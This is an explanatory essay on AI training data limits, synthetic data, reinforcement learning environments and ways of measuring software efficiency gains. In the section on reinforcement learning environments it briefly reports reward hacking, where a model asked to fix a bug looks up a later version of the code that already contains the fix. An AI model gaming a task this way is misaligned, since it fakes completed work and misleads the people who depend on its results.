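In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how good a model can get with 200 million tokens of text and unlimited compute. With the usual settings, more passes over the text or more parameters eventually made the model worse. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a setting that discourages memorisation by pulling parameters towards zero. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the standard one. They then used ensembling, which means training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Each model learns somewhat different patterns, so the average is more accurate than any one of them.

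When extrapolated to unlimited model size and an unlimited number of models, the full recipe needs 5.17 times less data than the usual one to perform equally well. Without extrapolation, an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each matched the usual recipe trained on 3.75 times as much data. Ensembling also helped when an existing 3-billion-parameter model was trained further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained this way on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training on 73 billion tokens.

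These gains take far more compute than ordinary training. If each of the five models made 16 passes over the data, as the recipe suggests, together they used about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 11,000 times the 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP that a Chinchilla-style run on the same 200 million tokens needs. No frontier developer can increase its compute that much, though partial versions of the recipe need less, and stronger weight decay needs no extra compute. The largest dataset in these pre-training tests was 1.6 billion tokens, and Kim and colleagues' claim that the advantage persists on larger datasets is an extrapolation.

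Changing the training task may help too. Diffusion language models learn to fill in masked words in any order, and some studies find that they learn more from repeated text than models that predict the next word. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that randomly masking part of the input makes training more data-efficient.

### Other media, private data and paid writers

With compute growing 5x a year, each doubling of usable data covers about ten months of compute growth. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in computer code could double the data available for a language model, so adding code covers about ten months of growth for a developer that hasn't already used it. The stocks of images and video are larger than the effective stock of text, but Villalobos and colleagues think they are still too small to prevent a shortage, and it is unclear how much a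 model learns about language from them.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text, enough to delay running out of training data by about a year and a half. They doubt that developers will use much of it. Training on private messages would violate users' privacy and invite lawsuits, the text is probably low in quality, and it is split among competing companies.

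Paying people to write doesn't work at this scale either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers do buy smaller datasets to teach models particular skills. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that data vendors spend large sums on companies' private code repositories, which record bugs and the engineers' fixes.

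### Synthetic data and model collapse

AI models can write text far faster than people. By 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Training on such text could cause model collapse, in which quality gradually declines as each generation of a model learns from the output of earlier ones.

A bell curve is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose you draw n samples from one, estimate its mean and variance, draw n new samples from the estimated curve, and repeat. Small samples tend to miss the tails, so the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is on average (1 − 1/n) times the true value. With 100 samples per generation, the variance falls on average by 1% per generation and by 63% over 100 generations. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a proof that the variance eventually shrinks to zero, so that every sample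 is the same. Similarly, a language model's text becomes more and more uniform.

In this example, developers discard the previous generation's data each time they train a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tested keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it. Models trained on the growing mixture did not collapse. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total than the last, so its errors do less damage.

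Researchers still disagree about how well combining real and synthetic data prevents model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites one result in which collapse persists in such mixtures, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* tests whether error grows without limit. Even if error stays bounded, a model can be worse than one trained only on real data, which *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes as the result of accumulating too much synthetic text. A steady supply of new real data seems to be the safest condition. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which adding some in every round of training prevented collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable if models train on synthetic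 data alone.

Simple versions of this loop also leave out checking the output, which matters a great deal in practice. If a program can verify a proof or run code, the developer can discard the failures, and the check adds information that the generating model didn't have. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, purely on synthetic data. Villalobos and colleagues found in 2024 that synthetic data improved models reliably only in narrow fields such as mathematics and code.

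Unchecked model-generated text can sometimes help as well. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original data. The new model clearly beat the old one. They say this is because the procedure works like an ensemble of the two models. But this was one round at a small scale, so it doesn't establish what happens after many rounds.

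### Reinforcement learning environments

Developers package the problems and checkers for reinforcement learning as environments and tasks. An environment consists of a setting, such as a file system or a copy of a website, and the actions the model can take in it, such as running code or clicking buttons. A task adds a goal, stated in a prompt, and a grader that scores the result. In a copy of Excel, for example, the goal might be to make a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the model's table with a reference solution.

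Some environments are much more elaborate. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation* describes Cirrus Sleep, a pillow manufacturer invented by the data company Turing, with financial records, performance reviews and office gossip. A simulated lawsuit includes more than 100 fictional documents.

For *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026), Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use them. Specialised startups make many of the environments. Older data companies such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now make them too, and AI developers are building more of their own. Most of the prices come from the interviews, and the one for a simple website comes from SemiAnalysis:

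| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| One contract | six or seven figures a quarter |

A customer that wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much.

The compute for training on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task in each training run, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. The compute then costs $480 per run, or $2,400 over five runs. The 500,000 figure is an extrapolation, and Mechanize sells environments, so it gains if customers buy expensive ones. Still, compute costs on this scale explain why a developer might pay $2,000 for a good task when a bad one costs $200.

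The interviewees' main worry about quality was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Builders usually need many rounds of testing to close such loopholes.

Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. The algorithm learns by comparing attempts, so if all of them fail or all of them succeed, it learns nothing. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time at the start. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Unlike text, which stays useful for the next model, tasks become too easy as models improve. Inc. Russia reports that the chief executive of Halluminate, which simulates finance work, estimates that environments must become twice as complex every six to eight months to keep improving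 frontier models. The copied websites stay useful for longer, and SemiAnalysis notes that developers reuse them for later models.

Developers spend a lot on training data, but far less than they spend on compute. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments over the next year. Barber and Denain compare this with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2026. At $1,000 a task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks, and by Mechanize's figures, training on them would cost another $2.4 billion in compute. For training data of every kind, *Feeding the machine* reports rough industry estimates of over $10 billion in 2025, mostly from about five companies, but warns that no good statistics exist.

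### What money can buy, and how fast

Developers can buy expert-written tasks, copied software and private code fairly predictably. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor took $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and that about 91% of it came from makers of foundation models. Supply can evidently grow fast when customers pay. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was fairly easy, and that managing them and checking their work was the bottleneck. Ordinary text is different, because developers have already collected much of the good public material and nobody can commission hundreds of trillions of new words.

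Developers can substitute compute for new text by repeating data, training ensembles of models and generating synthetic data. A developer with plenty of chips can therefore get around a text shortage more easily than one without, and if compute growth slows, growth in this source of data slows too. Forecasts that treat compute and data as independent inputs leave out this connection.

Some data can only be collected in the physical world. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* reports that the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks has 3,500 hours of demonstrations. At 30 tokens per second of video, that is under 400 million tokens, about 1/100,000 of the 41 trillion in the earlier example. Companies can speed up collection by paying more people to wear cameras or steer robots. Robots could also collect data while doing useful work, but they need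 a lot of data before they can do that work.

Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will eventually have to learn from real-world interaction to surpass human knowledge. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed go further in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, calling synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator and that agents should learn continually from their own experience. Synthetic data has helped in mathematics and code, which counts against so broad a claim, but the claim is more plausible for work that can't be checked quickly and reliably. A developer can run thousands of trials of such work in parallel, but if each takes a year to produce a result, the developer still has to wait a year for the first data.

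## How software progress is measured

Unlike a FLOP count, which describes a single training run, software efficiency can be measured only by comparing two runs. Researchers set a level of performance, find how much compute it took to reach that level at two different dates, and divide one figure by the other. For language models, central estimates of the efficiency gain range from about 3x to 20x a year. Much of that spread comes from how researchers set the performance level and where they get the compute figures.

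### Early comparisons with hardware

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covered older kinds of program, namely those for chess, Go, factoring large numbers, machine learning and two families of logic and optimisation problems. Grace concluded that the gains from better algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) summarises the study.

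Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale over four decades. Grace used published estimates of how many points a program gains when its hardware doubles in speed to calculate how much of this rise Moore's law could explain, and attributed the rest to software. Hardware and software each accounted for about half, but any error in the hardware estimate also affects the software estimate. Grace couldn't separate the two for factoring, where the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year while computing power rose 10,000-fold. Grace also warned that the results were probably optimistic, because people tend to measure problems on which they are making progress.

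A cleaner way to measure software progress is to run old and new programs on the same machine. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment with programs that solve logic problems. The 2019 programs on 1999 computers solved about as many problems as the old programs did on 2019 computers, so twenty years of software progress helped about as much as twenty years of hardware progress. They also cite a comparison of optimisation software between about 2001 and 2020. The programs became 9 times faster on one class of problem and 50 times faster on another, while computers became 20 times faster. Because these gains multiply, a user who upgraded both got speedups of 180x and 1,000x.

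### AlexNet with 44 times less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied the same idea to deep learning. They fixed performance at the level of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown retrained later networks from public code and measured how many FLOP of training each one took to reach 79.1%.

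AlexNet needed 90 passes over the training images, at about 0.77 billion FLOP per image for a forward pass. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The saving is

$$\frac{90 \times 0.77}{4 \times 0.39} \approx 44.$$

A 44-fold saving over seven years means that efficiency grew about 1.7x a year, or doubled roughly every 16 months. Moore's law would have cut the cost of each operation about 11-fold over the same period.

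Training to AlexNet's level in 2019 took 44 times fewer operations, and each operation cost 11 times less, so the total cost fell by a factor of 44 × 11 = 484. The factor of 44 compares numbers of operations, which don't depend on chip speed, so dividing it by 11 to remove hardware gains would understate software's contribution as a factor of only 4.

Measurements in dollars mix hardware and software progress. In a contest to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy, entrants cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOP needed for that accuracy had fallen by only a factor of 10 over four years. The rest of the saving came from cheaper chips and cloud services, and from less idle hardware.

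The 44x figure depends on details of the method. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain to 30x. A smoother schedule for the size of the training steps often changed a later network's measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. Efficiency grew at different rates on other tasks. In translation, a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled every six months.

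Hernandez and Brown thought their method underestimated progress. It measures efficiency gains only after someone first reaches a given level of performance, so it leaves out the advance that made AlexNet possible. Nobody knows how much compute a 2011 method would have needed to match AlexNet, and the amount might be enormous. They still combined their result with the growth in training compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000x and efficiency grew 25x, so effective compute grew 7.5 million times. Software accounted for about a fifth of that growth on a log scale.

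### A scaling law with time in it

Retraining every important language model would cost too much, so Ho and colleagues used published results from other researchers, along with 25 models that they tested themselves. They collected data on over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, and 231 had all the information they needed: parameter count, dataset size, date and loss on one of three standard sets of text. They used at most three models from each paper so that no single paper would dominate the data.

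They then took the Chinchilla formula and let each parameter and each token become more valuable over time:

$$L = E + A N^{-\alpha} e^{-pt} + B D^{-\beta} e^{-qt},$$

where t is the model's date in years after a reference year, and p and q are rates of improvement that the fit estimates. The two exponential factors make the penalties for small models and small datasets shrink each year even if N and D stay the same. The value of a parameter grows at a continuous rate of p/α, and the value of a token at q/β. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the growth rate of software efficiency is the sum of the two.

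In the preferred fit, α is 0.068 and p is 0.004, so the annual gain from parameters, p/α, is about 0.06. For data, β is 0.040 and q is 0.036, so the annual gain, q/β, is 0.90. The total is 0.96, and e^0.96 is 2.6, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of 2.6 each year. Repeating the fit on random resamples of the data gave a median halving time for the required compute of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x), which people usually quote as 3x. A later analysis with updated data kept the central figure but widened the interval to between 1.5x and 64x.

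The estimate of the total gain is more reliable than the estimates of its parts. Almost all of the gain appears in the data term, but neither of the two time coefficients is statistically significant at the usual level. When one is higher in a resample, the other is lower, and only their combined effect is stable. The result was also similar under different versions of the formula. Ho and colleagues tried about 90, and the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a median halving time of 7.8 months.

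A bigger difficulty is that newer models also tend to use more compute. Suppose capability grows in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and compute rises exactly 4x each year. A steady rise in capability would then fit equally well with compute having a large effect and software not improving, or with compute having a small effect and software improving fast. Only exceptions to the trend, such as small models from late years or models of very different sizes from the same year, can separate the two explanations. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scaling and new algorithms often arrived at the same time, which makes their contributions hard to tell apart.

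The method also measures how well models predict particular texts, mostly from Wikipedia, and it leaves out post-training. Newer models can read more of the preceding text before each prediction, which lowers their loss. By a rough calculation, the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the drop from all the algorithmic progress in the estimate.

### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

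Ho and colleagues used the same fit to estimate how much of the improvement between two particular models came from scale. The answer depends on the order in which the improvements are added. In an invented example, prediction error starts at 100, more compute cuts whatever error remains by 60%, and better algorithms cut it by 30%. If compute comes first, it removes 60 points, and algorithms then remove 30% of the remaining 40, or 12 points. If algorithms come first, they remove 30 points, and compute then removes 60% of the remaining 70, or 42 points.

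The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages over all possible orders. Compute gets (60 + 42)/2 = 51 points and algorithms get (12 + 30)/2 = 21, so compute's share is 71%. Ho and colleagues did this for four factors: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. Adding them in pairs gives these shares for some of their comparisons:

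| Models compared | Scale (parameters and data) | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to improved recurrent network (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% |

(A recurrent network is an older design that reads text one token at a time.) The range of 60% to 95% for compute therefore reflects which models Ho and colleagues compared, not a margin of error. The formula treats algorithmic progress as a function of date alone, so it attributes at most a year's worth of that progress to a pair of models released a year apart, however much the newer one improved. GPT-2 was much larger than the 2018 transformer and came out soon after it, so the formula attributed nearly all of the improvement to scale.

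An earlier study with a similar method attributed 25% to 70% of the gains in image classification to algorithms, a larger share than in language. Ho and colleagues suggest that the share in language fell because developers' spending on compute rose sharply, since they found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress.

### Better laboratories and bigger models

The formula also assumes that everyone who trains a model in a given year has equally good software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this could distort the result. For simplicity, suppose that only data limits the model. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

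$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - qt - \beta\,\varepsilon,$$

where ε is the amount by which a laboratory's software is better or worse than the average for that year. Ho and colleagues can't observe ε, so their fit leaves it out. This does no harm if ε is unrelated to the size of the dataset. But laboratories choose how much data and compute to use, and they probably make that choice after seeing how well their methods work.

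If the laboratories with the best software also train on the most data, the fit attributes some of the effect of their software to data. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of software progress, q/β, is too low. The bias is reversed if laboratories with better software use less data because they can beat their rivals without as much. Whitfill simulated both cases using the actual dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of 45% a year. The method gave an estimate of 16.5% when the correlation between software quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

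One piece of evidence suggests that the method overestimates progress. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed, such as those behind the Chinchilla formula, give a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate 0.04. Because the method divides by β, Whitfill suggests as a first pass that it might overstate progress by a factor of nine. This factor applies to the continuous growth rate, so 3x a year (ln 3 ≈ 1.10) would become 1.13x a year (1.10 / 9 ≈ 0.12).

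A correction of that size is hard to believe. At 1.13x a year, efficiency would take almost six years to double, yet the switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's alone cut the compute large models needed by a factor of 2 to 4. Ho and colleagues also compared models that had reached about the same loss at different dates, a method that doesn't require β. The compute needed to match a model's loss halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2, 6.9 months for Gopher and 14.9 months for Megatron-LM. These comparisons rest on few models and have selection problems, but all three imply at least 1.7x a year. Ho and colleagues think their exponents are low because most of their models fall in a range of sizes where the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws look alike. Whitfill's objection still makes the 3x figure much less certain than its original interval suggests.

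### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss on Wikipedia text is a poor guide to what recent models can do, but individual benchmarks don't last long enough to show a trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 study by Ho and others, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and fits

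$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that did, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

With this scale, researchers can fix a capability and measure how fast the training compute needed to reach it falls. According to Ho's Epoch AI essay, the study's main method gives 6x a year, ordinary least-squares regression gives 20x, and direct observation of models at similar capability levels gives 10x. The choice of method changes the estimate more than threefold.

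Direct observation is the easiest method to understand. The researcher draws a line through the models that reached a given level of performance with less and less compute, and reads the annual rate of progress from its slope. But few models fall near any one level, so the slope can be unreliable. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around five times less training compute. If the compute needed for that performance kept falling fivefold each month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. That rate is implausible, and it isn't clear that the difference between the two models reflects new software.

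Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, drew such lines through models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He used the models that had reached each level with the least compute so far, and included gains from post-training. His estimates ranged from 16x to 60x a year. Ho's list gives Scher's median estimate as 16x and his overall guess as 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

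Scher studies catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. This can be much faster than progress at the frontier, partly because followers can use distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing one. Analysts usually count only the compute used to train the new model, not the existing one. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the BERT model with 3% of its training compute, which looks like a gain of more than 30x. Scher's figure helps estimate how soon smaller companies could afford a capability, but it is probably too high for predicting when the leaders will reach a new one.

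### Estimates from time horizons and prices

Whitfill and colleagues avoid part of the selection problem by estimating the effect of compute separately. They used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same training methods. Within these families, a model's time horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8.

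If h, c and s are the continuous growth rates of time horizon, compute and software, and η is that power, then

$$h = \eta\,(c + s), \qquad s = \frac{h}{\eta} - c.$$

If the time horizon doubles every 7 months and compute grows 4x a year, then h is 1.19 and c is 1.39, so s = 1.19/0.454 − 1.39 ≈ 1.23, or 3.4x a year. With their own data, Whitfill and colleagues get s = 1.265, or 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9x to 37x.

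The estimate includes post-training and measures progress on practical tasks. But it applies a relationship found in two families of open models to other developers' models, and small changes in the inputs change the result a lot. *A Rosetta Stone* infers from its capability scale that time horizons double about every 5 months. Using 5 months instead of 7 in the formula raises the software rate from 3.4x to 9.8x a year. Much of the gap between the 3x and 10x estimates could therefore come from different assumptions about how fast capabilities have been rising.

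Prices are another source of evidence, and companies publish them even when they keep training compute secret. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score fell 5x to 10x a year. Some of that fall may reflect companies accepting lower profits, so the paper looked separately at open models, which any company can host and where competition should keep prices closer to costs. Dividing the fall in open-model prices by the fall in hardware prices left an improvement of about 3x a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as 3.22x, with a 90% interval from 1.54x to 6.75x, and notes that the rate depends strongly on the score chosen.

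This is the cost of running a model, which may fall at a different rate from the cost of training one. Under the Chinchilla rule, training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, so training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. If better software allowed a model with a third of the parameters, trained on a third of the tokens, to reach the same capability, training compute would fall ninefold. But if developers instead train a small model on more tokens than the rule prescribes, running costs fall while training compute barely changes or even rises. A threefold fall in running costs is therefore compatible with either faster or slower progress in training.

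Although old capabilities are getting cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models was rising 3x to 18x a year, because the models were bigger and did more reasoning.

### Gains from post-training

Nobody has a good estimate of how fast post-training improves each year, because developers publish little about how much compute they use for it. Most of the evidence is about one-off gains. Ho's Epoch AI essay cites a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, which estimated that individual techniques usually improved performance as much as 5x to 30x more training compute would. The essay also puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10x on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH, a set of competition problems.

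These multipliers don't translate directly into a yearly rate. A 10x gain that arrives once every two years averages 3.2x a year. If two techniques fix the same weakness, combining them also yields less than the product of their separate gains. The only general rate Ho found was 3x a year, from Anthropic's policy on managing the risks of its models. Anthropic called it an informal estimate and gave no reasoning.

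The missing data also distort estimates for training as a whole. If a developer uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning but a database records only pre-training, the resulting improvement is wrongly counted as software progress. This error grows as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training compute.

### Why the estimates disagree

The main estimates are:

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Interval or range |
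|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7x | none |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training compute for a given loss | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Training compute for a given capability score | 6x | 2x to 50x (95%, across model families) |
| The same study, direct observation | As above | 10x | 2x to 400x (range of results) |
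| The same study, least-squares regression | As above | 20x | 7x to 40x (95%) |
| MIRI (Scher) | Catch-up, including some post-training | 16x median, 20x overall guess | 2x to 200x (80%, for the guess) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training compute for a given time horizon | 3.5x | 1.9x to 37x (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running open models, adjusted for hardware | about 3x | 1.5x to 6.8x (90%, for GPQA Diamond) |

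Several of these estimates are close to 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the results of Ho and of Gundlach with a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and converts all three to halving times of 6 to 8 months. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three figures describe different quantities, which can have similar growth rates by chance. Ho and colleagues measured text prediction up to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of answering questions, and Amodei was giving his impression as an insider.

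The higher estimates mostly use newer models and benchmark scores. Progress may really have sped up since 2023, which Ho considers possible, but benchmark scores are also easier to inflate than loss. A developer can train a model for the kinds of question in a well-known test, which raises its score more than its general ability. *A Rosetta Stone* found signs of specialisation, though not necessarily of deliberate targeting: Claude models scored better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one about locating images. Ho would lower his estimate only slightly for benchmark targeting, because some of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

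Missing compute figures can bias the estimate in either direction. Progress looks too fast if the first model known to have reached a capability level used compute inefficiently, and too slow if the most efficient models are left out because their compute is secret. A reply in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* says that missing data would usually bias the estimate downwards, but concedes that starting from models like Grok is a problem. It adds that for three capability levels without the disputed models, the slopes are still steep, at 16x to 26x a year.

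Software progress can also be measured more simply, by comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and does much better on MMLU. Epoch AI estimates the software gain at 2x to 5x a year, based on how MMLU scores rose with compute among earlier GPT models. This estimate depends on a single pair of models and one benchmark, but it needed little correction for differences in compute.

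Ho's best guess for software progress in 2026, counting all training compute and including post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He admits it might change from day to day. The estimate is a judgement about conflicting evidence, and the gpt-oss comparison and the price data would support a lower figure. Experiments that test individual innovations could narrow the range, because the researcher decides how much compute each version gets.

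The width of the interval matters more to a forecaster than its centre. If training compute grows 5x a year, software supplies 30% of the log growth in effective compute if it improves 2x a year, 59% at 10x and 71% at 50x. Effective compute would take 3.0, 1.8 or 1.3 years, respectively, to grow a thousandfold. If training compute stopped growing and software somehow kept its pace, it would take 10 years at 2x, 3 years at 10x and under 2 years at 50x.

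## What the measured software gains consist of

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, are both transformers and share much of their design. If software had improved 10x a year between them, DeepSeek-V3 would use its training compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho doubts that changes to the algorithms can explain a gain that large. He thinks that better training data explains much of it, and that a few inventions that save more compute as training runs get bigger explain much of the rest.

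### Replacing one component at a time

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and others at MIT trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, then swapped individual components for older versions. For each swap they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The newer versions saved compute by these factors:

| Component | Change | Gain |
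|---|---|---|
| Activation function, applied to the output of each unit | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17x |
| Positional encoding, which marks the order of the tokens | sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44x |
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | after each layer to before it | 1.87x |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting the parameters | SGD to AdamW | 1.87x |
| Schedule for the size of the training steps | older schedules to cosine decay | under 1.05x |

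These gains overlap. The team also built an older style of transformer by reverting the activation function, positional encoding, normalisation and schedule together. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.43x more efficient than this one, but it was only 1.33x more efficient. The team suspects that an old component works badly in a modern design and better with the components it was originally used with. Papers that introduce a technique also tend to report a larger gain for it than later papers do.

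The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading kind of recurrent network before the transformer, with a transformer. At this small scale, the older transformer was 4.69x more efficient than an LSTM, and the modern one was 6.28x more efficient. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, the team could account for less than 100x of the 22,000x gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

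### Gains that grow with compute

The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, starting at 1.6 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each architecture:

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where 1.9 is the floor on the loss. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Reverting the four components had hardly changed the slope, but the LSTM's loss fell much more slowly as compute grew. The transformer's advantage over it was 6.3x at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at about 3 × 10¹⁶.

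If the gain G is a power of compute, the two measurements determine the exponent:

$$\gamma = \frac{\ln(26/6.28)}{\ln 30} \approx 0.42, \qquad G(10^{23}) \approx 6.28 \times (10^{8})^{0.42} \approx 14{,}000.$$

The fitted slopes give a slightly different answer. An LSTM matches a transformer when their excess losses are equal, and solving for the ratio of their compute gives

$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{T}}} \propto C_{\text{T}}^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} = C_{\text{T}}^{\,0.39}.$$

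From the same starting point of 6.28x, this exponent gives only about 8,000x at 10²³ FLOP. A change of 0.03 in the exponent removes over 40% of the gain.

The paper's own total is 21,400x at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, its compute frontier for 2025. This frontier comes from a trend line through notable models and is far below the compute used in the largest training runs. Moving from LSTMs to transformers that follow Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data contributes 846x, and switching to Chinchilla's rule contributes nearly 10x. The remaining factor of about 2.5 comes from the small components above and from mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. On a log scale, the transformer and Chinchilla's rule together account for 91% of the gain.

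The team calculated the figure for Chinchilla's rule and didn't train models to test it. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula describes loss correctly, then worked out how much more compute a developer needs to reach the same loss by following Kaplan's rule instead. The factor is about 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOP and grows with the budget, reaching about 7x at 10²³.

For 2012 to 2023, the period that Ho and colleagues studied, the same method gives a gain of 6,930x, or 2.23x a year. Their estimate of 22,000x is 3.2 times as large. Better data, better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) or many small innovations could explain the difference.

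### How fragile the extrapolation is

According to Ho's Epoch AI essay, the experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷. Reaching 10²³ FLOP means extending the curves by at least five orders of magnitude. The 26x measurement also depends partly on a fitted curve, because an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match a transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶, and no LSTM in the experiment used that much.

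Small errors in that measurement have large effects. If the true gain at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP were 20x, the exponent would be 0.34 and the gain at 10²³ FLOP would be about 3,300x. The paper's sensitivity analysis changes the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction. If the curves must still pass through the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total for 2023 ranges from 485x to 35,860x, compared with 3,360x before the change.

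The LSTM may also have had worse settings than the transformer. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut the loss of one of their LSTMs from 6.5 to 5.9. Other settings might help as much. Researchers long believed the SGD optimiser was far worse than Adam for transformers, until one group found settings that nearly closed the gap.

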